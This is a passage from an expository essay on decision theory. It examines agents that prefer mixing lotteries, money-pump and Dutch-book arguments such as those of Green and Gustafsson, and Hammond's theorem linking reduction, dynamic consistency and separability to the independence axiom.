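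In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson name two assumptions behind arguments of this kind, reduction and separability. Under reduction, only the final probabilities matter, so the agent plans for the mixture. After the toss, the agent treats the result as if there had never been a toss, since only what is still possible matters under separability.

### Paying to toss again

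Machina's mother tosses a coin to decide which of her children gets the treat, and Abigail wins. Under separability, the mother disregards the earlier toss when she chooses between giving Abigail the treat and tossing again. She prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she tosses again. If somebody charges her 10 cents for the second toss, she pays. When the coin lands, she faces the same choice, so she keeps paying for new tosses and never gives either child the treat.

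An agent with the mild form of the preference can be exploited in the same way if the seller keeps both options available. For example, the agent that multiplies two expected utilities is indifferent between $40 for sure and a 40% chance of $100. Suppose it gets one free toss between these options, and a seller then offers further tosses for $1 each. The table gives the scores after a toss has landed, with the two utility functions extended linearly below $0.

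| Fees paid so far | Keep the sure sum | Keep the gamble | Pay $1 for another toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.171 |
| $1 | 0.152 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| $2 | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.154 |
| $3 | 0.137 | 0.135 | 0.146 |

Tossing again scores highest in every row, so the agent keeps paying. Its third payment buys a toss that scores 0.154. By its own ranking, it would have done better to keep whatever the free toss gave it.

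This pump works only if the agent ranks lotteries after a toss just as it did before. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* attributes that assumption to Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, and contrasts it with Machina's view that the risks an agent has already borne still affect its later preferences. *When Fair Isn't Fair* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants most often chose the option with fair chances before the draw and switched to the one with fair outcomes afterwards. They abandoned their original choice, as the pump requires, but in favour of a different idea of fairness rather than a second draw.

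The mother can avoid most of the loss by looking ahead. Suppose the first toss is free, and she knows that the seller will then offer five more at 10 cents each. She will pay for the last one, because its result will stand. She refuses the one before it, because she knows she will pay for the last toss anyway, so this one would settle nothing. She refuses the earlier offers for the same reason, and pays 10 cents instead of 50.

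But she has still paid 10 cents for a fair toss when she had one for free. If the seller offers beforehand to go away for 5 cents, she'll accept, since that is less than the 10 cents she expects to pay.

### Green's pump

An agent makes book against itself when it accepts a series of trades that together guarantee a loss. Economists used to say that anyone who violates independence could be led to do this, apparently without writing the argument down. In *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, Green (1987) worked out when the claim is true.

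In Green's model, an outsider who knows the agent's preferences can split the agent's lottery into stages, so that the agent sees part of the uncertainty resolve before the rest. At any stage, the outsider can offer to exchange whatever the agent still holds for something else. The agent accepts anything it likes at least as much as its current holding, without considering what offers might follow. Its preferences are continuous and respect stochastic dominance.

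Suppose the agent with the product formula has $41.75 for sure. If its utility functions are linear between the amounts given earlier, it is indifferent, to the nearest cent, between this sum and an even mixture of $40 for sure and a 40% chance of $100. The outsider gives the agent the mixture in exchange for the $41.75, then tosses a coin to settle which part of the mixture the agent gets. On heads, the agent gets $40. On tails, it gets the 40% chance of $100, which the outsider offers to buy back for $40. The agent is indifferent between the two, so it sells.

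The agent therefore ends up with $40 however the coin lands, a loss of $1.75. The outsider takes no risk, since nobody has to draw the 40% gamble. If an indifferent agent might refuse to trade, the outsider can add a cent to each offer and still make a profit.

Green's Theorem 4 generalises this to any agent whose preferences are not quasi-convex, which means that it ranks some mixture M = pA + (1 − p)B strictly above both A and B. Write c(L) for the certainty equivalent of a lottery L. Since M is better than A and better than B, c(M) is greater than c(A) and greater than c(B). The outsider then takes these steps:

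1. Find the agent when it has c(M) for sure, and exchange this sum for M.
2. Resolve the first stage of M, which leaves the agent with A or B.
3. Exchange A for c(A), or B for c(B).

The agent finishes with c(A) or c(B), and both are less than the c(M) it began with.

The cautious agent with two utility functions for money can be exploited in the same way. It valued two gambles at $2,000 each and an even mixture of them at $2,250. An outsider can therefore sell it the mixture for $2,250, wait until the mixture yields one of the gambles, and buy that gamble back for $2,000, leaving the agent $250 poorer.

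When the preference for mixing comes from fairness, a similar series of choices can leave everyone worse off. Gustafsson argues in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* that ex-ante prioritarianism, a variant of utilitarianism that gives extra weight to people with worse expectations, has this problem. Suppose a planner adds up the square roots of two patients' expected utilities. A shared treatment that gives each patient a utility of 0.3 scores about 1.10. A fair coin toss for a full treatment, worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, scores about 1.41, so the planner prefers the toss.

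Once the coin has landed, one patient expects 1 and the other 0, which scores only 1. The planner now prefers a weaker shared treatment that gives each patient 0.26, because it scores about 1.02. Both patients end up with 0.26 when they could have had 0.3.

### Why quasi-convex preferences are safe from Green's pump

Green's Theorem 3 is the converse. If the agent has quasi-convex preferences and starts with a sure sum w, no series of acceptable exchanges can leave it with a result that w dominates.

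The first lottery the agent accepts must be at least as good as w. When a stage of that lottery resolves, the agent is left with one of its components. Under quasi-convexity, a mixture is never better than its best component, so at least one component is at least as good as w. Anything the agent accepts in exchange for that component is also at least as good as w, and the same reasoning applies at every later stage. So there is some sequence of outcomes in which the agent ends up with something at least as good as w.

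Because the agent respects dominance, it can't end up on that run of luck with a lottery that pays at most w and sometimes less. It must end up with either w itself or something that has a chance of paying more than w. In the second case, w doesn't dominate the overall result.

It remains to rule out the case where the agent ends up with exactly w on that run of luck and less on others. If one component of a mixture is worse than the other, the mixture must be strictly worse than the better component. Otherwise, a tiny improvement to the worse component would make the mixture better than both, which violates quasi-convexity. So if a lottery as good as w has a component worse than w, it must also have one strictly better than w. If the coin flip selects that better component, the agent then holds something with some chance of paying more than w.

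Green's outsider can exploit an agent that starts with a sure sum if and only if the agent strictly prefers some mixture to everything in it. The theorem rules out this exploitation for agents that satisfy betweenness, even though most of them violate independence. It also rules it out for a rank-dependent agent with a convex weighting function, such as Buchak's risk-averse agent.

### When the agent's wealth is already risky

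Agents that dislike mixing lose their protection against such losses if they start with a lottery. Green's Theorem 2 shows that an outsider can take money from any agent that violates independence if the agent starts with the right lottery and the outsider can see the lottery's outcome.

Suppose Buchak's risk-averse agent has a utility equal to the number of dollars and the risk function f(p) = p². It values an 80% chance of $100 at 0.64 × 100 = $64. The agent starts with a coin toss that gives it this gamble on heads and $64 for sure on tails. Overall, that is a 40% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $64 and a 10% chance of nothing, which the agent values at

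0.9² × 64 + 0.4² × 36 = $57.60.

Before the toss, the outsider offers to replace the gamble on heads with a sure $64, for a fee of $5. The agent would then have $59 for certain, so it accepts. If the coin lands tails, it gets the same $64 it would have got anyway. If the coin lands heads, the outsider offers to exchange the sure $64 for the original gamble. The agent is indifferent between them and agrees. Either way, the agent ends up $5 worse off than if it had made no trades.

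The general proof uses the same exchange. If independence fails, there are two equally good lotteries F and G such that mixing G with some third lottery H is better than mixing F with H in the same proportions. The agent starts with the mixture of F and H and pays to have F replaced by G. If the chance event then leaves the agent with G, the outsider swaps it back for F.

The outsider must be able to see how the initial lottery turns out, because F must depend on the same events when the agent gets it back. Otherwise, the outsider may sometimes lose money and would have to trade with many agents to profit on average.

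Green's Theorem 1 states that an agent that satisfies independence never accepts a series of exchanges that leaves it with a lottery dominated by its initial one. Under independence, if a replacement is acceptable after a chance event, it was also acceptable beforehand as part of the whole lottery. The agent's prospects therefore never get worse by its own ranking, as they would if it ended up with a dominated lottery.

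Green concludes that the argument strongly supports quasi-convexity but gives only qualified support to independence, because it counts against a quasi-convex agent only if the agent has the kind of risky wealth that exposes it to a loss. This is a real difference between liking and disliking mixing, though it may not be large in practice, because few people's wealth is certain.

### Does the agent see the offers coming?

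Green's agent would avoid the loss if it looked ahead. While it still had $41.75, it would foresee that the outsider was going to turn the mixture into a sure $40, so it would refuse the first exchange. Its mistake might therefore be short-sightedness rather than the preference for mixing.

Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, warn more generally that such arguments can mislead. Some leave their assumptions about choice over time unstated, and others change the available options partway through in a way that alters the agent's situation. Diecidue and Wakker prefer to define a Dutch book without a sequence of offers, as a set of preferences for which the preferred options pay less in total, in every possible case, than the options they replace.

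That definition avoids the problem of timing, but it applies to many agents. Suppose someone prefers $9 for sure to a bet that pays $20 on heads, and also to a bet that pays $20 on tails. The two bets together always pay $20, while the two sure sums total $18, so this ordinary risk aversion already counts as a Dutch book. Diecidue and Wakker therefore require outcomes to be measured in units of utility, which they think is reasonable when the stakes are small. Their test can't single out a preference for mixing.

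*Money-Pump Arguments* keeps the sequence of offers but requires the agent to know all of them in advance. Gustafsson argues that losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality, so a convincing pump must work on an agent that knows the whole scheme and plans accordingly.

### A pump for agents that look ahead

Gustafsson's pump requires an agent that prefers A to B but prefers a mixture of B and C to a mixture of A and C in the same proportions. An agent that likes mixing has such preferences if we let C be A. Suppose it prefers A to B, and prefers a mixture of the two to A. The mixture of B and C is then the mixture of B and A, which the agent prefers to A, and the mixture of A and C is just A.

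If the agent is indifferent between A and B, we first have to make B slightly worse. In the product formula example, A is $40 for sure, and we lower B from a 40% chance of $100 to a 39% chance. A scores 0.16 and B now scores 0.152, but an even mixture of them still scores about 0.176.

The agent starts with the mixture, in which heads gives it the 39% gamble and tails gives it $40. It knows the seller will make up to two offers. Before the toss, the seller will offer to leave for $1. If the agent refuses and the coin lands heads, the seller will offer to exchange the gamble for a sure $40.

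| Plan | What the agent ends up with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | The mixture | 0.176 |
| Pay $1 before the toss | The mixture, less $1 | 0.167 |
| Refuse to pay, then exchange the gamble on heads | $40 for sure | 0.160 |

The agent would like to refuse both offers. But it can see that if the coin lands heads, it will prefer the sure $40 to the gamble and make the exchange, so unless it pays now, it will end up with $40 for sure. It prefers the mixture less $1 to that, so it pays. However the coin and the gamble turn out, it finishes with exactly $1 less than if it had refused both offers.

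Gustafsson cites earlier versions of this pump, including one by Peter Hammond from 1988. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, which Gustafsson also cites, criticises Hammond's argument for the axioms of expected utility theory but constructs a related argument in the style of a Dutch book.

An agent that looks ahead thus avoids Green's pump but is vulnerable to Gustafsson's. An agent that considered each offer without looking ahead would refuse to pay the $1, since it prefers the mixture to the mixture less $1. It would then make the exchange on heads and end up with a sure $40. It ranks this below the mixture, but it hasn't paid for something it could have kept for free, because the mixture might have given it nothing.

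Agents that dislike mixing also lose the protection of Green's Theorem 3 when they look ahead, because the theorem covers only agents that compare each offer with their current holding. Suppose Buchak's risk-averse agent has $64 for sure and knows that a seller will toss a coin and, on heads, offer to exchange the $64 for an 81% chance of $100. The agent values this gamble at $65.61, so it would accept.

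But before the toss, the agent values getting the gamble on heads and $64 on tails at only about $58.32. It would therefore pay the seller $5 not to make the offer, leaving it with $59 when it could have kept $64. An agent with foresight can thus start with a sure amount and lose money, whether it likes or dislikes mixing.

### The premises of Gustafsson's argument

The argument uses backward induction, in which the agent works out what it would choose at the last decision and treats that as settled when it makes an earlier one. Gustafsson needs to assume only that the agent stays rational, and expects to stay rational, at points it can reach without having chosen irrationally. A common objection to backward induction, that an agent who has already acted irrationally might do so again, has little force here because the agent pays at the first offer and has no further choices.

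The argument also assumes separability, which is why we can expect the agent to make the exchange if the coin lands heads. Tails is no longer possible at that point, so the agent compares the gamble with $40 and takes the $40.

The argument also assumes a continuity principle: if an agent strictly prefers one option to another, it will pay at least some small amount to get the option it prefers. This ensures that the seller can charge something. Without this principle, an agent could avoid the loss by preferring the mixture to A but refusing to pay anything for it.

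The argument that the payment shows irrationality depends on a premise called unexploitability. Under this principle, if an agent knows what decisions it will face and could keep what it has by refusing every offer, it is irrational for the agent to follow a plan that leaves it with the same thing minus a payment.

Gustafsson also assumes that the situation is possible, and that preferences are irrational if they would force the agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation. The idea is that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck, so the argument doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to meet such a seller. The argument also assumes reduction, because Gustafsson defines the objects of preference as probability distributions over final outcomes. An agent that distinguished "$40 on heads and $40 on tails" from "$40" might not have the preferences that the pump needs.

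If the agent strictly prefers A to B, the money pump doesn't assume completeness or transitivity. It is therefore harder to resist than Gustafsson's arguments for stronger versions of independence, which need both axioms. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, the step of making B slightly worse relies on transitivity and on the principle that making one possible outcome of a lottery worse makes the whole lottery worse. Few defenders of mixing would want to reject either of these. Even the mother, who violates dominance by her own ranking of outcomes, presumably agrees that a toss is worse if losing it also costs a dollar.

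### Is paying for commitment exploitation?

By paying the $1, the agent gets a lottery it prefers to the sure $40 it would otherwise have ended up with. A sophisticated chooser, which predicts its own future choices and plans around them, is paying for commitment. It would pay at most about $1.79 here, because the mixture less that amount is no better than the sure $40. So this pump can take away what the agent gains from mixing, but unlike repeated tossing, it can't leave the agent with something it likes less than A.

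One objection to the pump is therefore that the agent never had the option of keeping the mixture for free. Refusing both offers is a possible plan, but the agent can't make the second refusal in advance, and it knows it won't refuse when the time comes. Such a plan is not "securable", Gustafsson's term from his discussion of the same objection to a pump for cyclic preferences.

Gustafsson replies that the payment may well be rational given the agent's preferences, but that the argument is against the preferences themselves. Those preferences are why the agent can't count on itself to refuse.

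A comparison with ordinary commitment supports this reply. Someone who hands over their car keys before a party accepts a small inconvenience because they expect drink to change their judgement. The agent with the product formula expects no such change. It ranks lotteries the same way before and after the toss, and learns only how the coin landed. The seller also creates the problem that the fee solves, merely by promising to offer the agent something it will be glad to accept. An agent that maximises expected utility would never pay to prevent such an offer, unless accepting it would affect how other people behaved.

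The preference for mixing is a disadvantage even when no seller profits from it, because the agent needs a way to commit itself whenever it will see the coin land while it can still change its mind. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that an agent with a strict preference for randomising will, in some circumstances, avoid information and care about when uncertainty resolves. The mother, for example, would rather have somebody else toss the coin out of sight and hand over the treat than see the result while she still holds the treat.

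If the agent can commit for free, for example by having a machine draw the final outcome in a single step, it keeps the mixture and pays nothing. Gustafsson would count this as a different decision problem, because the option of committing belongs in the decision tree with the other options. A seller can also charge for that option, so that the agent again pays to keep the mixture.

The reply is less convincing about what the agent could have kept for free. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if the agent can follow it intentionally, and stipulates that every plan in the pump is available. But a sophisticated chooser that accepts separability is sure that it will make the exchange on heads, and it is hard to see how it could sincerely intend to refuse. Unexploitability doesn't apply to the agent's payment if it can't form that intention, and the agent has no reason to pay if it can form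 the intention and would stick to it.

The pump therefore gives an agent that likes mixing, looks ahead and accepts separability a reason to change something, but it doesn't establish that the agent should change its preference for mixing. According to Gul and Lantto, Machina similarly complained that arguments of this kind rely on an unstated assumption of separability over time, even though agents that violate independence already reject the same principle for choices made at a single time.

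## Can the agent simply keep to its plan after the coin lands?

The agent in Gustafsson's pump would have no reason to pay if it could trust itself to refuse the exchange after heads. Whether it can rationally refuse depends on separability. Most of the debate starts from a theorem about decision trees.

### Hammond's theorem

A decision tree lays out an agent's choices, and the chance events between them, in the order they occur. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) studied choice rules that apply to every such tree. In the terms used here, he showed that any agent satisfying reduction, dynamic consistency and separability must also satisfy independence.

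A small decision tree shows why. The agent receives C with probability 1 − p and chooses between A and B with probability p.

1. Before the chance event, planning to choose A amounts to the mixture pA + (1 − p)C, and planning to choose B amounts to pB + (1 − p)C. By reduction, the agent ranks the two plans as it ranks these mixtures.
2. By dynamic consistency, an agent that reaches the choice picks the option that belonged to the better plan.
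3. By separability, C no longer matters at that point, so the agent picks whichever option it would pick if somebody simply offered it A or B.

The agent therefore ranks A above B exactly when it ranks pA + (1 − p)C above pB + (1 − p)C, which is independence.

In this tree, when C is A, an agent that likes mixing has to violate one of the three premises. The agent in Gustafsson's pump, for example, ranks an even mixture of $40 and a 39% chance of $100 above a sure $40, but takes the sure $40 over the 39% chance alone.

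The theorem covers only chance events with positive probability. In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, Hammond notes that allowing zero probabilities would make the agent indifferent between all lotteries. If the agent has no chance of reaching a choice between A and B, planning to take A yields the same lottery as planning to take B, so the agent is indifferent between the plans. Separability would then make it indifferent between A and B themselves.

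The premises are more persuasive in a concrete case. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* retells one that Howard Raiffa published in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you get a prize Q. If you draw a white one, you choose between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 you announce what you would choose, at 9:00 you draw a white ball, and at 9:05 you choose. If you think your choice should neither depend on what Q was nor differ from what you announced, you can't make the Allais choices, because setting Q at $1 million gives the first Allais pair and setting it at nothing gives the second.

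In the paper on games, Hammond grants that such theorems "do not really justify Bayesian rationality", but says that they oblige critics of expected utility theory to explain how to make a sequence of decisions. The critics have offered several explanations, each of which drops a different premise.

### Counting the risk already borne

Machina would drop separability. On his view, a risk that the agent has run is gone in the sense that the agent has borne it, but it still matters. Lotito sets out how such an agent decides. It puts each remaining option back into the original lottery, with the missed branches at their original probabilities, and compares the results using its original ranking V. If a fair coin has landed heads, and tails would have given T, the agent scores an option X by

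V(½X + ½T)

instead of V(X).

After Abigail wins the toss, the mother can give her the treat, which completes a lottery in which each child had an even chance. If the mother tosses again, Abigail must win twice, so her overall chance was only 1/4 and the other child's was 3/4. The mother prefers the even lottery, so she hands over the treat and wouldn't pay 10 cents for another toss.

The same formula blocks the money pumps. In Gustafsson's pump, keeping the gamble after heads completes the mixture and scores 0.176, while swapping it for $40 scores 0.160. The agent therefore refuses the swap, and because it knows in advance that it will refuse, it doesn't pay the seller to leave. Green's outsider fails at the same step, because the agent won't accept $40 for a gamble that completes a mixture worth $41.75.

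Garrabrant's couple reason similarly when they refuse to switch from Atlanta to Boston after Bob fails to get the job. The California branch still matters to them even though it didn't happen. Such agents are often called updateless. They learn which branch they are on but keep to the policy that was best before they knew.

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed a close relative of this view, resolute choice, in a 1990 book. As Lotito explains it, an agent at a later point in a tree can judge its options in three ways:

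- by whether they continue a plan that it judged best at the start
- by how good they seem now that it has arrived
- by how good they would seem in a new tree with no past

Dynamic consistency requires the first two judgements to agree, and separability requires the last two to agree. A resolute chooser follows its original plan even though it would have chosen differently in a new tree.

Lotito treats resolute choosers and Machina's agents as the same kind of agent because they make the same choices, but their motives differ. The mother in Machina's example wants, all things considered, to hand over the treat. McClennen's resolute chooser needs something like willpower, because it carries out its plan even when it would prefer to choose differently at the time.

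Hammond's 1976 example shows how much willpower keeping to a plan might take. A person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. Their second choice is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. But once they start, addiction will make them prefer to carry on. A naive chooser starts and becomes an addict, a sophisticated one never starts, and a resolute one starts and then stops as planned. The resolute drug-taker is hard to believe in because the drug changes what the person wants. After a coin toss, an agent that likes mixing still has the ranking of lotteries it used to make its plan, so it seems fairer to expect that agent to keep to it.

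### Problems with keeping the past in view

Suppose two people who follow the product formula each hold a 39% chance of $100. One got it when a coin landed heads, and would have got $40 on tails. The other received it as a gift. If somebody offers each of them $40 for the gamble, the first refuses and the second accepts, although they have the same tastes, options and beliefs about what will happen next. Many people find this absurd, and separability rules out this kind of difference.

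*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) in effect defends the first person. It takes the best argument for separability to be that agents without it end up badly off by their own standards. That argument can't show that an agent's behaviour over time is irrational if the agent's attitude to uncertain prospects is part of what it wants, and not only a means to good outcomes. The person who got the gamble from a coin toss wanted an even mixture, and gets one by refusing the $40.

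It is harder to say when the past begins. The couple chose Atlanta as their fallback whenever the chance of California was above 1/12. Suppose Bob had an 80% chance of the job in March, a 5% chance by the end of April, and a rejection letter in May. The couple should then move to Atlanta if they count from March, but to Boston if they count from the end of April.

A defender could say that the relevant past begins when the agent first makes a plan. This suits the mother, who takes up the question of the treat on a particular afternoon, but it suits investors less well, since they have been taking risks all their lives and have planned around few of them. The agent also can't be free to move the starting point whenever it makes a new plan. If it moves the starting point to after the coin lands, it will take the $40 and the pumps will work again.

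Wakker (1997) raises a further difficulty in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, arguing that if the missed outcomes matter, so do the choices that the agent would have made on the missed branches. In the mother's case, what she should do after heads depends on what she would have done after tails. Suppose she would have tossed again after tails. If she gives Abigail the treat after heads, Abigail's overall chance is then 3/4, whereas a second toss after heads restores even odds.

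An agent that overlooks this can still lose money. Suppose the agent with the product formula has $40.33 and trades it for a fair coin toss between two gambles. Gamble A gives a 40% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and gamble B gives a 20% chance of $100, a 44% chance of $40 and otherwise nothing. After the toss, the seller unexpectedly offers $40 for whichever gamble the agent got.

| Gambles the agent would sell | Score of the whole lottery |
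|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1637 |
| A only | 0.1649 |
| B only | 0.1800 |
| Both | 0.1600 |

If the toss yields A, and the agent assumes that it would have kept B, selling raises the score from 0.1637 to 0.1649. If the toss yields B, and the agent assumes that it would have kept A, selling raises the score to 0.18. So it sells in both cases and is certain to end up with $40, a loss of 33 cents. The agent counted the risk it had borne, but it was wrong about what it would have done if the toss had gone the other way. To avoid the loss, it has to choose a policy covering both outcomes, which here is to sell B and keep A. Wakker proposes a "strategic" method of updating for such cases.

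In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) rejects any such reliance on the past. He treats an agent that reaches a new point in a tree as if it faced a fresh tree. He calls preferences "prerational" if some way of behaving across all trees avoids every consequence the agent would predictably regret. Hammond proves that such preferences must be complete and transitive and must satisfy independence, and he concludes that the preferences in the literature inspired by Allais and Machina are irrational.

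He models regret on an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A car buyer is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, which seems small next to the price of the car. The buyer then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

The car buyer accepts the correction once he sees it, but the mother might not. She could agree that she would toss the coin in a fresh choice and still be content to give Abigail the treat. Hammond quotes a proposal by Itzhak Gilboa that behaviour is irrational for a person only if they would want to change it after seeing it analysed. If the mother stays content, she passes that test. Hammond prefers to ask whether the behaviour has regrettable consequences, but he defines these by comparing only what is still available at each point, which excludes the missed branches. Someone who thinks the missed branches count has no reason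 to accept that definition.

Some evidence suggests that people find it hard to keep to such plans. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, had people choose before and after a signal about a ball drawn from an urn. Most of those who disliked ambiguity violated separability, dynamic consistency or both, and they were more likely to satisfy separability than dynamic consistency. The experiment wasn't about coin tosses, and it doesn't show which principle is rational. But it suggests that when people's preferences force them to choose between the two, they more often abandon the plan.

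### How far may a choice depend on the past?

Gul and Lantto accept Machina's point that consistency alone doesn't restrict how an agent ranks lotteries, because an agent with any ranking can find the best plan and follow it. But they ask which kinds of dependence on the past are reasonable, and propose three conditions weaker than separability.

One of Gul and Lantto's conditions, weak consequentialism, applies when everything the agent can get at a later point was also available at the start. If one of those options is a lottery that the agent originally judged best, choosing it must still be optimal. Gul and Lantto reason that such an agent has no cause for disappointment, since the best lottery is still available, and no cause for elation, since no new option has been added.

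This condition is enough to rule out a preference for mixing. Suppose the agent with the product formula can take $40 or toss a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets a 40% chance of $100. If it lands heads, the agent can choose between taking $40 and tossing again, with the same two prizes.

| Plan | Overall lottery | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take $40 at once | $40 for sure | 0.160 |
| Toss, and take $40 on heads | Even mixture | 0.180 |
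| Toss, and toss again on heads | One part $40 to three parts gamble | 0.175 |

At the start, the agent judges the even mixture best. After heads, a second toss offers the same mixture, and the only alternative is $40, which was also available from the start. So the condition requires that a second toss be optimal. But the plan that includes a second toss scores lower than the plan that stops after one, so the agent can't both satisfy the condition and carry out its best plan.

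This is the mother's second toss in another form. Gul and Lantto suggest in a footnote that her case is about fairness in dividing an indivisible prize, and so may matter less to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. That seems reasonable for the mother, but it doesn't cover the agent in the table, which cares only about money. A defender of that agent can instead dispute their reasoning, arguing that the second toss is a bad idea after heads because the first toss already gave the gamble its half of the probability, which matters whether or not anyone feels elated or disappointed.

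Another of their conditions is that an agent should be able to settle each later choice without settling the others. Suppose you are deciding how to get to work, and two plans are equally good:

- drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny
- take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny

Gul and Lantto think that driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny must then be just as good. Without this condition, an agent can't solve a decision tree by working backwards one choice at a time.

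An agent that likes mixing violates the condition that parts of two best plans always combine into another best plan. Suppose the agent can choose A or B after either result of a coin toss. Taking A on heads and B on tails is a best plan, and so is the reverse. But combining A on heads from the first plan with A on tails from the second gives A for sure, which is worse. This is inconvenient for the agent, which must coordinate its choices across two branches when only one will happen. It is a weaker argument against the preference itself, because preferring to mix means wanting different things on different branches.

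The remaining condition lets the agent use a different utility function in each tree, as long as it maximises expected utility within that tree. The function might depend on what the agent is used to, for example. Whichever function it uses, no mixture of available lotteries can be better than every one of those lotteries.

Gul and Lantto prove that each of the three conditions is equivalent to betweenness if the agent's behaviour in trees follows a single continuous ranking of lotteries that respects dominance. They regard this as strong support for betweenness. The result does show that the past can affect an agent's choices a good deal without giving it a preference for mixing. For instance, a disappointment-averse agent violates independence and separability but satisfies all three conditions.

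### Valuing one stage at a time

An agent can keep both dynamic consistency and separability if it gives up reduction. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1998) lists a 1990 paper by Uzi Segal among the works that take this approach. The agent starts at the end of the tree, replaces each lottery there with its certainty equivalent, and keeps the highest-valued option at each choice. It then does the same at each earlier stage, a procedure Sarin and Wakker call folding back. The agent will always want to follow its plan, because when planning it values each later choice as it will on arrival.

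The procedure removes the preference for tossing a coin between gambles. The agent with the product formula values a 40% chance of $100 at $40. When it considers a toss between that gamble and a sure $40, it replaces the gamble with $40. Both outcomes of the toss are then worth $40, so the agent gains nothing by tossing. The same is true for any ranking that respects dominance, since a toss between two sums can't be worth more than the larger one.

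Gustafsson's money pump then fails. The agent values the 39% gamble at $39, so it is glad to swap the gamble for $40 if the coin lands heads. It never wanted to keep the gamble, so it doesn't pay to make the seller leave.

The agent still isn't an expected utility maximiser. If a machine draws the same final prizes in one step, with a 20% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40 and a 30% chance of nothing, the agent values the lottery at $41.75. The order of the stages matters too. Suppose the agent first learns whether it has won the $100 and, if it hasn't, later learns whether it gets $40 or nothing. It values the second stage at $25, and a 20% chance of $100 with $25 otherwise is again worth $41.75 to it. So it would pay up to $1.75 to have the uncertainty resolved in this order instead of by a coin toss followed by the gamble, even though the prizes and probabilities are the same and it has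 no decisions to make along the way.

Some people do care about when they get news, so this isn't absurd in itself. But the agent originally mixed because it liked the final odds, and now it has to care about how it reaches them.

Giving up reduction does not help the mother. Each result of her toss is a sure outcome, so there is no later lottery to replace with a certainty equivalent, and the toss is as attractive as before. If she accepts separability, she will still want another toss after the coin lands. Folding back therefore removes the mild form of the preference when a toss comes before a gamble, but it does not remove the strong form.

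Sarin and Wakker identify another problem. If an agent accepts the axioms of rank-dependent utility and applies that theory at every stage, one would expect its valuation of whole strategies to satisfy the same axioms. They show that for rank-dependent and betweenness theories, this happens only if the agent departs from expected utility in at most one stage. An agent with a set of probability distributions can depart from expected utility at every stage and still satisfy the same axioms overall, but only if the set is rectangular, which removes the advantage of tossing a coin before an ambiguous bet.

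### Planning around one's future self

The remaining premise is dynamic consistency. A naive chooser violates it without noticing, by making a plan and later abandoning it. A sophisticated chooser anticipates the change and considers only plans it expects to carry out.

McClennen compared these agents with a resolute one using an example that Lotito works through. An agent prefers $2,400 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. It can choose between two routes. The risky route has a 66% chance of ending with nothing, and otherwise leads to a choice between $2,400 and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. The safe route has a 34% chance of paying $2,401, and otherwise pays $1.

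| Chooser | What it does | Resulting lottery | Rank at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Takes the risky route planning to gamble, then takes $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400 | Third |
| Sophisticated | Takes the safe route | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 | Second |
| Resolute | Takes the risky route and then gambles | 33% chance of $2,500 | First |

The naive chooser ends up with a lottery that the safe route dominates. The sophisticated chooser avoids this, but gets something it ranks below the best lottery, because it doesn't trust itself to go through with the gamble. The example doesn't depend on a taste for mixing. For an agent that has one, the $1 it pays in Gustafsson's pump is the same kind of loss.

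McClennen's classification of the sophisticated chooser differs from the one used here only in its labels. Here, dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan judged best at the start, which the sophisticated chooser doesn't do. McClennen would call the sophisticated chooser dynamically consistent, since it carries out every plan it adopts. In his classification, it violates the part of reduction that requires a plan to be equally acceptable whether the agent carries it out step by step or commits to all of it at once.

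Edi Karni and Zvi Safra modelled sophisticated choice as a game among agents, one for each point at which the person must choose. Each agent chooses what it prefers, given what the later agents will do. Lotito reports that Karni and Safra thought it "unreasonable" to suppose that someone would adopt a plan while knowing that they will later prefer to abandon it, and called such a plan self-deceiving. This objection has some force against McClennen's chooser, since we need an account of how resolving to do something makes one do it. It has much less force against Machina's agent, who doesn't expect to want to abandon the plan later.

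### What consistency demands

Depending on the assumptions, requirements on choice over time may place no constraint on an agent's ranking, or may force it to satisfy full expected utility theory. Green's result about agents that judge each offer as it comes and Gul and Lantto's result both fall between these extremes. Border and Segal (1994) reach a conclusion of a different strength, stated in their title, *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*. The table assumes that the agent respects dominance and has continuous preferences.

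| Assumptions | What the ranking must satisfy | Room for a strict preference for mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction and dynamic consistency | Nothing more | Yes |
| Dynamic consistency and separability, without reduction | Nothing more, for lotteries drawn in one step | Only for lotteries drawn in one step, not for a toss that comes before a gamble |
| Reduction and separability, with no looking ahead, for an agent that starts with a sure sum and must not be open to exploitation | Quasi-convexity | No |
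| Reduction and dynamic consistency, with any of Gul and Lantto's three conditions | Betweenness | No |
| Reduction, dynamic consistency and separability | Independence, and so expected utility | No |

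## What happens when players in a game like or dislike mixing?

Game theorists rely on mixed strategies, but whether a player is willing to use one depends on its attitude to mixing.

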